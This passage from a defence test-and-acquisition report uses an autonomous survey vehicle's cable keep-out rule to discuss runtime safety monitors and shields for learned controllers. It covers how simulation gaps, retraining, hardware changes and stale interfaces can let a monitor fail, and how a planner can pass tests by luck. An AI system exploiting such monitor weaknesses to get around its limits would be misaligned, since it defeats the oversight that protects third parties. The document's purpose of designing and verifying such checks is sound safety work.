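The stopped-monitor test shows whether the steering starts the fallback at the first missed check, a detail that a designer could easily overlook. The vehicle travels 20 m between checks and needs another 60 m to turn. It ends its turn at 700 m if the fallback starts at the first missed check, but at 680 m, which breaks R-1, if the steering waits for a second.

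A reasonable program would do most of this testing in simulation. It could run 30,000 missions under a realistic mix of conditions to support a claim that the violation rate in the simulator is at most about 0.01%, then use a boundary search and fault injection to look for weaknesses. If each simulated mission took a minute, 100 computers would finish the 30,000 in five hours. The team could then repeat the fault tests on the vehicle's real computer and run perhaps 20 missions at sea.

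Twenty missions at sea without a violation would support a limit of only 14%. Their main purpose is to check the simulator. If the simulator predicts a closest approach of 560 m and the independent track shows 500 m, the 30,000 simulated missions lose much of their value as evidence, even though the vehicle complied.

### How well simulation predicts live tests

A simulator can hide real failures when it is less demanding than reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. It can also raise false alarms, so that engineers spend time fixing faults that exist only in the simulator. Of the 235 studies in their review, mostly on automated driving, only 61 measured the gap between simulation and reality in more than one way, for instance by comparing both sensor data and vehicle motion. More realistic camera images do not prove that a system that passes in simulation would also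 pass on the road.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving, similarly concluded that a simulator may be good enough to test route planning but not perception or hardware timing. For the cable, a simple map might be enough to test whether the planner obeys R-1, but not whether the sonar can find an uncharted cable.

Measurements of the gap vary with the task:

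- *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared learned controllers for a small drone in simulation and in flight. A measure that penalises errors more the longer they last rose by 35% to 60%, although the controllers still settled on the right position in the end.
- In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), a learned controller undocked a small robot aboard the International Space Station. The robot stopped short of its 0.5 m target but within the allowed margin.
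- Chambers and colleagues repeated six of their simulated failures on a real drone, and four of them occurred again. In one of the four, a pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

The drone results are the most relevant to a keep-out rule because both failures that did not recur involved geofences, the virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross. The real drone often registered a breach earlier than expected. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a program that tests a keep-out rule in simulation should check early whether the simulated boundary behaves like the real one.

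### Flight tests of learned controllers

The US Air Force has done much of its live testing on the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights in December 2022 in which AI agents fought simulated opponents while staying inside real airspace boundaries. One of the programs involved in these flights later flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights for this program and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

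A 2025 project called Have Remy trained agents to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in increasingly detailed simulations. At least five then flew in about six live flights against a simulated missile. By Lockheed Martin's count, the flights included over 100 test points (individual trials), according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The agents mostly flew as the crews expected. Once, however, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

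The clearest test of constraints on this aircraft used a human pilot instead of a learned controller. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew software that gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches an acceleration limit, an altitude limit or a geofence. The pilot tried to break these limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights, and the software prevented it every time.

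The zero-failure formula shows how little such numbers could support, even if every test had been clean:

| Tests | Number | Upper limit if all were clean | Main reason the limit does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, December 2022 | 12 flights | 22% | Engineers changed the agents between flights. |
| Dogfighting program | 21 flights | 13% | The flight-critical software changed throughout. |
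| Have Remy | Over 100 test points | 3% | Several different agents flew. |
| Singletary and colleagues | 14 scenarios | 19% | A pilot chose difficult inputs on purpose. |

In the first three, the software changed between tests, so the tests are not repeated trials of one system. This matters more than the small number of tests. Singletary and colleagues' tests are better evidence than the 19% figure suggests, because the pilot was trying to break the limits, which is a much harder test than ordinary flying. But they covered few situations, and a learned controller might find a way past the limits that the pilot did not try.

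These flights show that learned controllers can move from the simulator to a real fighter, which was the main aim. They don't show how often such a controller would break a prohibition. The Air Force continues to work on this. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports tests in April 2026 of safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by the user. On a smaller scale, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which neural network controllers flew drones standing in for spacecraft while a monitor enforced limits on position and speed.

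### Keeping live tests safe

A live test of a prohibition must give the system a real chance to break the rule without causing the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The easiest way is to simulate the hazard. The survey vehicle's software locates the cable only from its chart, so the team can mark a cable on the chart where none exists. The software will treat it as real, and a violation will damage nothing. The simulated missile in Have Remy served the same purpose.

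The Air Current reports that the X-62A also has a safety system, first proven in the 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits, and a safety pilot on board who can take control. For the dogfights, the team started with defensive manoeuvres before letting the aircraft close to within 2,000 feet of each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes similar precautions planned for a test of a neural network controller. The test team would plan every scenario in advance and simulate it first, and a human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test area.

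An uncrewed vehicle has no safety pilot, so the test range has to provide a substitute. One option is the protective wrapper described in the guidebook, which cites *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) for an example from Johns Hopkins. In a 2018 paper, Lutz described work to connect the Johns Hopkins tool to other military systems and bring it to the Edwards test range. The survey vehicle's test monitor would have to be on board because radio does not reach a submerged vehicle. If the vehicle went too deep, left the test area or ran past its time limit, the monitor could release a weight to let it float to the surface.

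A range monitor can also hide the violations the team is looking for. Suppose it stops the vehicle on six of 300 runs because the vehicle seems about to enter the zone. The vehicle never enters, so the record shows no violations and appears to support a limit of 1%. Counting the six stops as violations raises the limit to about 4%. Some of those runs might have ended safely, but the team cannot know which, so 4% is the figure to report unless simulation of the six runs shows that the vehicle would have turned away in time.

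## Re-verifying constraints after software and model updates

Version 3.2 of the survey vehicle's route planner has completed 30,000 simulated missions without entering the 500 m zone around the cable. If the simulated conditions are realistic, that supports a violation rate of at most about 0.01%. The contractor then retrains the planner on new survey data to save battery power and delivers version 3.3. The simulation results are evidence only about version 3.2, because version 3.3 has not completed any missions.

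After changing hand-written software, engineers do regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything. To save effort, they choose the tests that use the changed code. The review *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this relies on changes having local effects, which is not a safe assumption for autonomous systems. The assumption is even less safe for a retrained model.

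*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two versions of a module can differ. Qin and colleagues trained each module of a simulated two-armed robot four times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The robot's task was to fit a peg into a hole. Run alone, the four versions of the reaching module succeeded in 88%, 27%, 5% and 3% of trials. Replacing the best version with one of the others cut the complete robot's success rate by 31 to 59 percentage points. Qin and colleagues trained every version from scratch. A light update to an existing model would usually change less, but developers can't tell how much less without testing it.

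### Which results survive the retraining

Some of the evidence for version 3.2 never depended on the planner, so it also applies to version 3.3:

| Evidence for version 3.2 | Use for version 3.3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the monitor keeps the vehicle out of the zone | Still stands | It covers any heading the planner might output, within stated limits on speed, current and navigation error. |
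| Direct-approach test | Still stands | A script replaced the planner. |
| Trials of the 0.5% navigation error | Stand for the kinds of movement tested | A planner that turns far more often may cause larger errors. |
| Timing of the monitor on the vehicle's computer | Repeat if the new model needs more computing power | The planner and the monitor may share a processor. |
| T-14, the leg parallel to the cable | Repeat | The old planner chose the track. |
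| 30,000 simulated missions | Repeat | The old planner chose every route. |
| 20 missions at sea | Keep as a check on the simulator | They do not show how the new planner behaves at sea. |

The first row is consistent with Hobbs and colleagues' argument that engineers need not re-verify a monitor for each new planner. That argument holds for a guarantee that covers every possible command, but not for a success rate such as "the fallback turn works 99.9% of the time", because the rate depends on the situations in which the planner triggers the fallback.

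Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated car to test how further training of a controller affects the value of its safety monitor. They saved the controller at several stages of training, recorded each version driving without a monitor, and then replayed the drives with a monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Further training sometimes reduced the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. It could also make the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe, because the monitor handled the remaining errors badly. The simulation was simple and the controller immature, so the study shows that this effect can occur but not how common it is.

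The same could happen to the survey vehicle. Suppose its fallback fails once in 10,000 ordinary uses, but once in 10 when the current is stronger than the monitor allows for. In 100,000 missions, version 3.2 triggers the fallback 1,000 times, 10 of them in strong currents, which leads to about 1.1 violations. Version 3.3 triggers it 100 times, but 20 of those are in strong currents because the new planner uses currents to save power. That leads to about two violations, so the cable is at greater risk even though the fallback is triggered a tenth as often. Another 30,000 simulated missions would probably not reveal the difference, but a count of fallbacks in strong currents would.

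### A procedure for each change

A program can handle version 3.3, and most other changes, in five steps:

1. Classify the change. It may affect a learned model, ordinary code, the monitor, hardware, mission data or the constraint itself.
2. Follow the trace links from the changed item to the constraints that depend on it. The planner leads to R-1, SC-1 and H-1. Engineers also need to check anything that shares a processor, power supply or sensor with it.
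3. Select the tests to repeat.
4. Compare the results with those of the previous version.
5. Renew the risk acceptance for the new version.

The first two steps make up a change-impact analysis. The size of an edit does not reliably indicate its class, since changing one number in the monitor can matter more than replacing all the vehicle's display software.

In the third step, simulated missions take few enough resources that testers can repeat all of them. Choosing which missions to repeat matters more at sea, where 20 missions of 60 hours each would occupy one vehicle for 50 days.

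Conventional test selection tools do not help with a retrained model. Qin and colleagues found that a tool that checks for source code changes would select no tests, because the training code was identical, while a tool that checks the parameter file would select every test. Measuring how differently the versions moved did not identify the best module either.

Qin and colleagues' method tests the new module alone and runs the complete robot only if the old and new modules score within 10 percentage points of each other. They tried it on 48 replacements, of which 24 made the robot worse (counting one tie). The method caught 15 of the 24 with half as much testing as running the complete robot every time. Running the complete robot every time caught only 12, mainly because both methods accepted a drop of less than five points. A similar allowance on the cable rule would let the violation rate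 rise from zero to almost 5%. The nine missed regressions suggest that such a shortcut is better for choosing which tests to run first than which to skip.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to make some retesting unnecessary. It calculates a range for each parameter within which the model provably keeps a minimum score on its old task. If retraining moves a parameter out of its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. On several image and text benchmarks, the updated models did about as well as those from established methods that offer no guarantee.

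However, the calculation becomes less precise in deeper networks, and for the larger models the researchers updated only the final layer. The guarantee also covers only an average score, so a sonar classifier could keep its guaranteed accuracy and still start to miss one type of cable it used to find. The method therefore cannot yet replace testing whether a system still obeys a prohibition.

### Comparing two versions

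An overall score can barely change even when individual results change greatly. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested a video model on 506 pairs of clips, each with one physically possible and one impossible event, and ran every pair at four settings. With the model unchanged, correcting a scoring fault in the test harness, the software that runs and scores the tests, moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the outcome of 11 tests. Three of those tests had passed at every setting and now failed at every setting.

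A second revision raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 outcomes, 114 of them for the worse. The number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because it excluded ties, and more tests ended in a tie, with the model right in two of the four settings and wrong in the other two.

The survey vehicle's test team should therefore run planner versions 3.2 and 3.3 on the same 30,000 scenarios, with the same currents and navigation errors, and compare the closest approach on each mission. Even if neither version enters the zone, the comparison could reveal, for example, 400 missions on which version 3.3 passes more than 100 m closer to the cable, which would be good candidates for tests at sea. If the simulator has also changed, the team should first run version 3.2 on the new simulator so that it can tell whether the planner or the simulator caused a difference.

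Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that a bad planner will pass by luck. A planner that breaks the rule on 1% of missions has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a violation. If the contractor submits 10 such planners, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The program should keep a record of failed candidates and retest the chosen one on scenarios the contractor has not seen.

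The last step is risk acceptance. MIL-STD-882E requires a new acceptance if a change raises the risk, but nobody knows whether the risk has risen until the tests are complete. The official who accepts the risk could save time by setting conditions in advance, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends specifying acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. For example, the official might agree to accept any retrained planner that has no violations in 30,000 simulated missions, triggers no more fallbacks in strong currents than version 3.2 did, and leaves the monitor unchanged. Any other version would need a separate decision. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration similarly allows pre-planned model updates if developers can show in advance that the updates are safe.

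### Changes outside the planner

The evidence can also expire when nobody has touched the planner:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A heavier sonar | The fallback turn takes the vehicle at most 60 m closer to the cable. | Measure the turn again and reset the monitor. |
| A new operating area | Currents stay below 0.5 m/s, and the chart shows every cable. | Check both, and rerun the missions with local conditions. |
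| A new closed area in the orders | Every permitted route has a safe way out. | Check the routes against the new list. |
| Changed rules of engagement for an armed vehicle | An approval to fire lasts 30 minutes. | Enter the new limit and test that the vehicle rejects an expired approval. |
| Drift in field data | Navigation error stays within 0.5% of the distance travelled. | Recalibrate the sensors or widen the margin. |

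The heavier sonar could cause the vehicle to break SC-1 even though the rule, the planner and the monitor's code are unchanged. Suppose the extra weight means that the turn takes the vehicle 100 m closer to the cable instead of 60 m. At 40 km after a fix, the monitor still acts at an estimated distance of 780 m. With the full navigation error of 200 m and 20 m of travel between checks, the vehicle can come within 460 m of the cable, which is closer than SC-1 allows.

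In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) showed in simulation that a safety shield can fail when the vehicle changes and the shield is not updated. A learned controller steered a simple vehicle past 10 obstacles, while the shield corrected any command that would leave too little room to brake. They then changed the vehicle's mass and braking force but left the shield as it was. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavier or its brakes were weaker. At the weakest brake setting, a quarter of the original force, the vehicle needed four times the stopping distance that the shield assumed.

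Giving the shield the correct values eliminated collisions at every setting tested. Also retraining the controller made little difference in most cases, so the shield was the part that needed correcting. But the simulator supplied the correct mass and braking force automatically. A real program has to detect that these values have changed and then measure them, which is probably harder than updating the shield.

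Field data can help with this. Each time the survey vehicle gets a fix, it can compare the new position with its own estimate. After 40 km the two should differ by no more than 200 m. If the typical difference grows from 80 m to 170 m over six months, perhaps because marine growth is affecting a speed sensor, the program can act before the error exceeds 200 m. The worst errors could be missing from the data, however, because a vehicle that never returns may leave no log.

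Onboard software can also look for inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents such monitoring as a way to check that design assumptions still hold during operation. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) suggests that a warning could lead to restricted operation and a review of the safety case. For the survey vehicle, an unfamiliar type of seabed could be a reason to head away from the cable and to retest the sonar classifier afterwards.

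### How far constraints stay invariant

Fasano and Silva want the constraints in the sidecar to remain stable while contractors retrain or replace the mission software. They call the constraints "invariant" but describe negative requirements as "dynamic life-cycle artifacts". The two descriptions are compatible if "invariant" means only that updating the mission software does not change the constraints. New laws, orders or knowledge of a hazard can still change them.

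The idea works well in this limited sense because versions 3.2 and 3.3 have to obey the same rule, so a tester can compare them fairly. Even with the sidecar, Fasano and Silva require programs to check every modification of the mission software against the constraints. However, the triggers they emphasise are changes to models, data and algorithms, and a program that watched only for those could miss the heavier sonar.

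Some parts of the cable constraint will also change much more often than others. Its purpose, to avoid damaging the cable, may last as long as the vehicle. The 500 m limit depends on the hazard analysis, the 0.5% margin on the navigation system, and the 780 m trigger on how the vehicle turns. The list of Protected Cables can change with each mission. Freezing all of these together would make the constraint easy to audit but eventually wrong.

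Changing the constraint can also invalidate an earlier pass, even if the software has not changed. If new analysis raises the limit from 500 m to 600 m, the minimum at the end of test T-14 rises from 750 m to 850 m. Version 3.2 held 762 m in that test, so the logged result that passed under the old minimum fails under the new one.

### Testing as a continuing activity

The guidebook describes three methods that would support this work. The first is continuous testing, in which a single team runs repeated tests that combine contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testing starts early, uses automation and continues after fielding. Automated tests could run each new planner through the simulated missions before it goes to sea.

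The guidebook acknowledges that contracts and sustainment arrangements may not provide for repeated testing, and that the work becomes harder as systems grow. It also acknowledges that expecting the different kinds of testing and operator training to fit together efficiently may be optimistic, and that "current policy does not always support continuous T&E processes". Time is also a limit. If 20 missions at sea take 50 days, a program with one test vehicle and a new release every month cannot run all 20 for each release.

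Code isolation reduces retesting by separating safety-critical software from everything else. Developers use a separate environment for each, so a change to noncritical software needs only limited tests, while critical modules still get comprehensive ones. Setting this up takes time and money, and according to the guidebook, the full benefits require an open, modular architecture.

On the survey vehicle, the monitor is clearly critical, and the software that compresses sonar images for storage probably is not. The planner is harder to classify. Terrosi and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep testing the planner and monitor together, but an acquisition program that has paid for a monitor will be tempted to call the planner noncritical because most updates will affect it.

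Even an update to the image software could delay the monitor's checks if the two share a processor. A 10-second delay in one check would let the vehicle travel another 20 m toward the cable. The guidebook warns that modular designs can obscure dependencies between components, so testers should measure such effects before they rely on the separation.

The third method, post-acceptance testing, continues after the service has accepted the system. According to the guidebook, this is justified because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Programs monitor fielded systems, run regular tests in realistic scenarios and use red teams, who deliberately try to make the system fail. Such testing requires permanent staff and infrastructure, can disrupt operations, and creates data that the program must protect.

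Frequent updates reduce what a program can learn this way. Suppose 20 survey vehicles each complete 50 missions a year, and an independent track shows no violations. If the software stayed the same all year, those 1,000 missions would support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the violation rate. With a new planner every month, each version would complete only about 83 missions, enough to support a limit of about 3.5%.

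## Acquisition documents and contracts that could carry constraints

Repeating tests for every new route planner takes simulator time, days at sea and data that only the contractor has. The contractor has to hand over the data only if its contract requires it, and the program office can book the vehicle and the simulator only if its plans include them. The cable rule therefore has to appear in several documents, which different people write at different times. Many of those people will never see the hazard analysis behind the rule.

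### The documents a constraint passes through

The table shows how the cable rule moves through the documents of a typical program. Small programs combine some of these documents, and the approving official varies with program size.

| Document | Who writes and approves it | What the cable entry contains | If the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of operational need | The command that will use the vehicle drafts it, and the service's requirements staff approve it. | The outcome to avoid, and why | Officials may drop the rule to save money because no user asked for it. |
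| System specification | The program office's engineers write it, and the program manager controls changes. | SC-1, R-1 and their numbers | The contractor has nothing exact to build to. |
| Acquisition strategy | The program manager writes it, and the official who authorises the program approves it. | Who builds the monitor, and which data and rights the government will buy | The program has no budget for the monitor or the data. |
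| Systems engineering plan | The lead systems engineer writes it, and a more senior official usually approves it. | Who owns each margin and trace link, and which reviews check them | A heavier sonar changes the turn, and nobody resets the monitor. |
| Test strategy or master plan | The program manager writes it with the test organisations. Senior test officials also approve it for programs they oversee. | The evidence, the facilities and the changes that trigger a retest | Nobody books the 50 days at sea. |
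| Contract | The program office drafts the technical parts, and a contracting officer signs. | The specification, the work and the data to deliver | The contractor can charge extra to build or test the rule. |

Of these documents, only the contract binds the contractor, and the specification does so only as part of it. The others direct the government's own staff. A program could describe the cable rule in all its plans but leave it out of the contract, and then have to pay for a change to get it built. If the rule is in the contract but not in the statement of need, an official looking for savings years later might cut the monitor because it is expensive and has no stated purpose.

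DoD already addresses corrosion in nearly all of these documents. The Defense Acquisition University's *Additional Design Considerations* puts the cost of corrosion to DoD at over $20 billion a year. It quotes an instruction that requires the lead systems engineer to include corrosion control in the systems engineering plan and the sustainment plan, and to make sure that testers verify it. Older guidance on the same page extends this to the acquisition strategy, the test master plan, the schedule, the budget, the specification and the contract, under which the contractor delivers its own corrosion plan.

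A program office could replace "corrosion" with "behaviour constraints" in that list and have most of a method for this stage. Corrosion has the advantage that two DoD policies require every acquisition program to plan for it. It is also a familiar problem with established specialists, whereas a program may have nobody assigned to follow the cable rule from one document to the next.

### The requirements process since August 2025

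The statement of need has changed most. Under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, reviewed and approved important requirements documents from all the services. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, set out the end of that system in a memorandum of 20 August 2025. An official copy of the memorandum, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November 2025. A law firm's summary of the acquisition reforms, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, also includes the memorandum.

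The memorandum ordered the Joint Staff to start dismantling JCIDS immediately. The council had to stop approving individual services' documents as far as the law allowed, and each service became responsible for its own requirements. The council now ranks "Key Operational Problems" for the whole force each year. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommends funding for the highest-ranked problems from a reserve that begins with the fiscal year 2027 budget. A new mission engineering office works on the same problems with industry and runs experiments. The manual for JCIDS's replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, followed on 15 January 2026.

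A service's document now counts as a joint requirement only if the vice chairman signs a memorandum giving the legal basis. The Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments to deal with it. This matters for the cable because one of the losses in the hazard analysis was a crisis with another state, which would affect far more than one service. JCIDS review might not have caught a missing constraint of this kind, but it did send the document to people outside the service that wanted the vehicle.

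Each service is writing its own replacement for JCIDS. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), signed on 10 July, tells staff to stop drafting new documents in JCIDS formats. Documents already under review may continue, so programs of similar age may work from different formats for some time.

The main new document is the System Attribute Requirements Document. It replaces the Capability Development Document, which set out the performance a new system needed, and two similar documents for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. The command that leads the work drafts it with a team of requirements, acquisition and budget staff. A board of generals and senior civilians then reviews it electronically before a headquarters official approves it. For a problem outside the service's existing plans, a sponsor first needs permission to write a separate Mission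 Needs Statement.

The survey vehicle would be a Navy purchase, so the Air Force document is only a guide to how its statement of need might look. In November 2025, the Navy's own acquisition instruction was still an April 2022 edition with JCIDS in its title, according to a table in Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

### Whether the new process has a place for prohibitions

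A sponsor may put a prohibition in the Air Force's new document, but the interim guidance does not prompt sponsors to do so. The document lists "performance attributes", the qualities a system needs to meet an operational gap. The guidance tells sponsors to keep addressing six attributes from JCIDS: force protection, survivability, sustainment, energy, interoperability and exportability. None of the six concerns what a machine must not do. The Air Force provides examples of the formats separately on request, so a template could still include a field for prohibitions.

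This gap predates the reform. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, observed that most systems' only "must NOT" requirements concern safety and cybersecurity. Programs typically handle these as certifications, which separate authorities grant outside both development and testing. A rifle's safety certification covers whether the rifle might explode in the user's face or burn the user's hands, but not whether somebody might shoot at friendly troops, because the military deals with that by selecting and training soldiers. An autonomous system has no soldier to train, so, as Tate and Sparrow point out, many of those limits have to be built into its design. The documents that govern design then need to include them.

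The Defense Acquisition University page describes affordability caps, which limit what each unit may cost to buy and what the system may cost to sustain. DoD treats these caps as equivalent to key performance parameters, the most important requirements in a capability document. DoD therefore has experience of ranking upper limits as highly as minimum requirements, although checking a price is much easier than checking that a vehicle never approaches a cable.

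Two features of the reform could weaken a prohibition even if it is included. First, the new document identifies "Minimum Viable Attributes" for the initial delivery and leaves the rest to later versions. Sonar resolution can sensibly start modest and improve, but if the cable rule is left for the second delivery, the first vehicle will go to sea without it. Second, the Office of the Secretary of War told the services to give acquisition staff more flexibility to trade performance for speed or lower cost. A team under pressure could treat the distance from the cable as another performance figure to trade.

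An entry for the cable rule should close off both possibilities. One version might be:

> **Protected seabed infrastructure.** The vehicle shall complete its surveys without endangering any cable on the commander's protected list. The first delivered vehicle must have this attribute. The program may not trade it away to improve cost, schedule or survey coverage without approval from the official who validated this document. The requirement exists because the vehicle could damage a cable or cause a crisis with a state that mistakes its survey for sabotage.

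The 500 m limit appears in the specification instead of this entry. If the entry included the limit, the program would have to return to headquarters each time engineers revised the vehicle's stopping distance.

Urgent purchases leave less time to develop and test constraints. The U.S. Air Force is trying out a process for immediate combat needs that should deliver a first capability within six months if it needs little integration, or 12 months if it needs more. The air commander may also relax the test requirement to allow technology one step less mature than the normal minimum. The 20 test missions at sea would take 50 of the roughly 180 days in the six-month schedule. A program on that schedule could hardly develop a constraint from scratch, so it would have to reuse wording, a monitor and tests from an earlier vehicle.

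### The cable rule in a test plan

The test strategy or master plan is where the constraint acquires a budget. Tate and Sparrow argue that DoD's usual way of managing risk does not fit here, because it concentrates on identified risks that are serious and reasonably likely, at a probability of around 5%. For an autonomous system, the program has to show that catastrophic outcomes nobody has identified are extremely rare, and the argument has to persuade people outside the program office. A test plan entry for the cable could look like this:

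| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | SC-1 and R-1, which control hazard H-1 |
| Evidence | A proof for the monitor, 30,000 simulated missions, fault tests on the vehicle's own computer, and 20 missions at sea |
| Violation | A true distance below 500 m, an estimated distance below the R-1 minimum, or a stop by the range monitor because the vehicle seemed about to enter the zone |
| Measurement | A position track independent of the vehicle's navigation |
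| Resources | 100 computers for five hours per planner version, and one vehicle for 50 days |
| Data from the contractor | Each planner version in a form that runs in the government's simulator, and full mission logs |
| Retest | After any change to the planner, monitor, turning distance, navigation system, operating area or constraint |
| Decision supported | Risk acceptance for a named software version and survey area |

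The row on contractor data is the most likely to go unmet, because the test team cannot enforce it. If the contract does not require the items listed in that row, the simulated missions will have to wait while the program office negotiates for them. The test lead should therefore see the draft contract.

Testers should also leave time in the schedule for unexpected problems. Tate and Sparrow compare autonomous systems with bridges. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear before it is built, but no comparable theory predicts how well an autonomous system will perform, so developers have to experiment. Under DoD's traditional process, programs are supposed to have mature technology before full-scale development starts, so that later cost and schedule are predictable. But developers may discover well after that point that a system's planner triggers the monitor 10 times per mission,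 and they may need several rounds of retraining to correct it.

### The Software Acquisition Pathway

The survey vehicle's planner would probably follow DoD's software pathway even if the hull followed another. The pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase. Lugo and Davis explain that in the planning phase, a program produces a functional strategy and a value assessment instead of a traditional, fixed set of requirements. It also produces strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. The Air Force has kept its existing process for its software statement of need, which it calls a Software Capability Needs Statement.

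In execution, the developers repeatedly plan, code, build and test. They first aim for a minimum viable product, an early version good enough for users to try, and then deliver further increments. DoD Instruction 5000.87 of October 2020, which governs the pathway, requires programs to deliver new capability at least once a year. The survey vehicle's contractor, with a new planner every month, would easily meet this requirement.

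On this pathway, the cable rule fits better among the conditions that every release must meet before it goes to the fleet than in the backlog, the ranked list of work from which developers choose what to build next. Developers remove a backlog item once they have built it, but the cable rule has to hold in every later version too. In the backlog, the rule would also have to compete for priority with features that users have requested. With 50 constraints and 12 releases a year, the program will have to run 600 release checks annually, so it will have to automate most of them.

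The pathway's emphasis on users creates another difficulty, because the constraint also protects parties who do not use the software. Survey teams lose data on every mission because the planner stays 800 m from the cable, so they may ask for a smaller margin. The cable's owner and the neighbouring state that might mistake the vehicle for a saboteur take no part in these discussions. The program office has to represent both, and it can cite the entry in the statement of need when it refuses the survey teams.

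Staff will also have to consult documents beyond the pathway's own instruction. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that govern or guide software programs. Of these, 18 would apply to a Navy program, and the other two are the Army's and Air Force's own rules. They found that controls specific to AI were scattered across the supplementary documents. An armed vehicle would also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons.

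### What the contract should require

The contract can divide the cable rule between three parts. The specification contains the rule itself. The statement of work sets out tasks, such as analysing how each change affects the constraint. The Contract Data Requirements List names the data the contractor must deliver, and a description attached to each item fixes its content and format. The Defense Acquisition University page shows the same division for corrosion. For the cable, the list might include:

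| Deliverable | When | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The planner, in a form that runs in the government's simulator | Every release | Repeating the 30,000 missions |
| Logs of estimated position, error bound, proposed heading and monitor decisions | Every test mission | Finding out whether the planner, monitor or navigation caused a violation |
| A record of changes to code, training data and settings | Every release | Choosing which tests to repeat |
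| Measured turning distance and navigation error | After every relevant hardware change | Resetting the distance at which the monitor acts |
| Results for planner versions that failed | Every release | Checking that the chosen version did not pass by luck |

The last item is the hardest to get because few companies voluntarily disclose their failures. A contractor will probably ask for more money to deliver it, or at least for a promise that the government will not use the failures against the contractor in the next competition.

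Vendors may also resist the logs. Tate and Sparrow expect that testers will need new ways to record what an autonomous system perceives and why it selects an action. A vendor may see these recording tools as an attempt to obtain intellectual property that the government has not paid for, or as a risk that its secrets will leak. Settling this is cheapest before the contract award, while companies are still competing.

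### Rights to models and test data

A right to use the training data is of little use if the contractor never has to deliver the data, and a delivered file is of limited use if the government may not show it to another company. Under DoD's long-standing rules, the government's rights in software and technical data depend largely on who paid for the development. The government gets the broadest rights in work it fully funded and much narrower rights in what a company developed with its own money.

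A learned planner can easily involve both private and government funding. A company might train a general model at its own expense, then adapt it to the survey vehicle with government money and government sonar data. The adapted model is a single file of parameters, and nobody can separate the privately funded part from the rest. The contract should state which rights cover that file, so that the parties don't argue about it when the Navy wants a second company to retrain the model.

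To check R-1, testers need a copy of the planner they can run, the logs, and a full description of the messages the planner exchanges with the monitor. They do not need the planner's parameters or training data, which become important if the government wants another company to retrain the planner or if the original company goes out of business. A program with little money should secure the logs and the interface first, and price the model and training data as options.

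Commercial products make even this harder. According to the Defense Acquisition University page, vendors of off-the-shelf products do not have to provide design information and often forbid buyers to reverse engineer them. The same page advises programs to consider beforehand whether they will be able to instrument a product, test it and find out what each upgrade changes. If a vendor supplies a commercial sonar classifier without giving notice of changes, the program cannot tell when its test results no longer apply.

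### Interfaces and prototype agreements

Fasano and Silva warn that a program may lose track of a constraint that exists only in one vendor's proprietary code. They want constraints written in terms that do not depend on a particular architecture and linked to interfaces and tests that will outlast a change of supplier. For the cable, the government would own the document that defines what passes between the planner, the monitor and the steering.

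Omissions in that document can have large effects. Suppose the navigation software reports a position that is 30 seconds old, and the monitor's developers assume it is current. At 2 m/s, the vehicle may be 60 m nearer the cable than the monitor calculates. With the largest permitted navigation error, a turn that should end 500 m from the cable would end at 440 m, even though both pieces of software could pass their own tests. The interface document needs to state the maximum age of each position report, and the monitor must allow for it.

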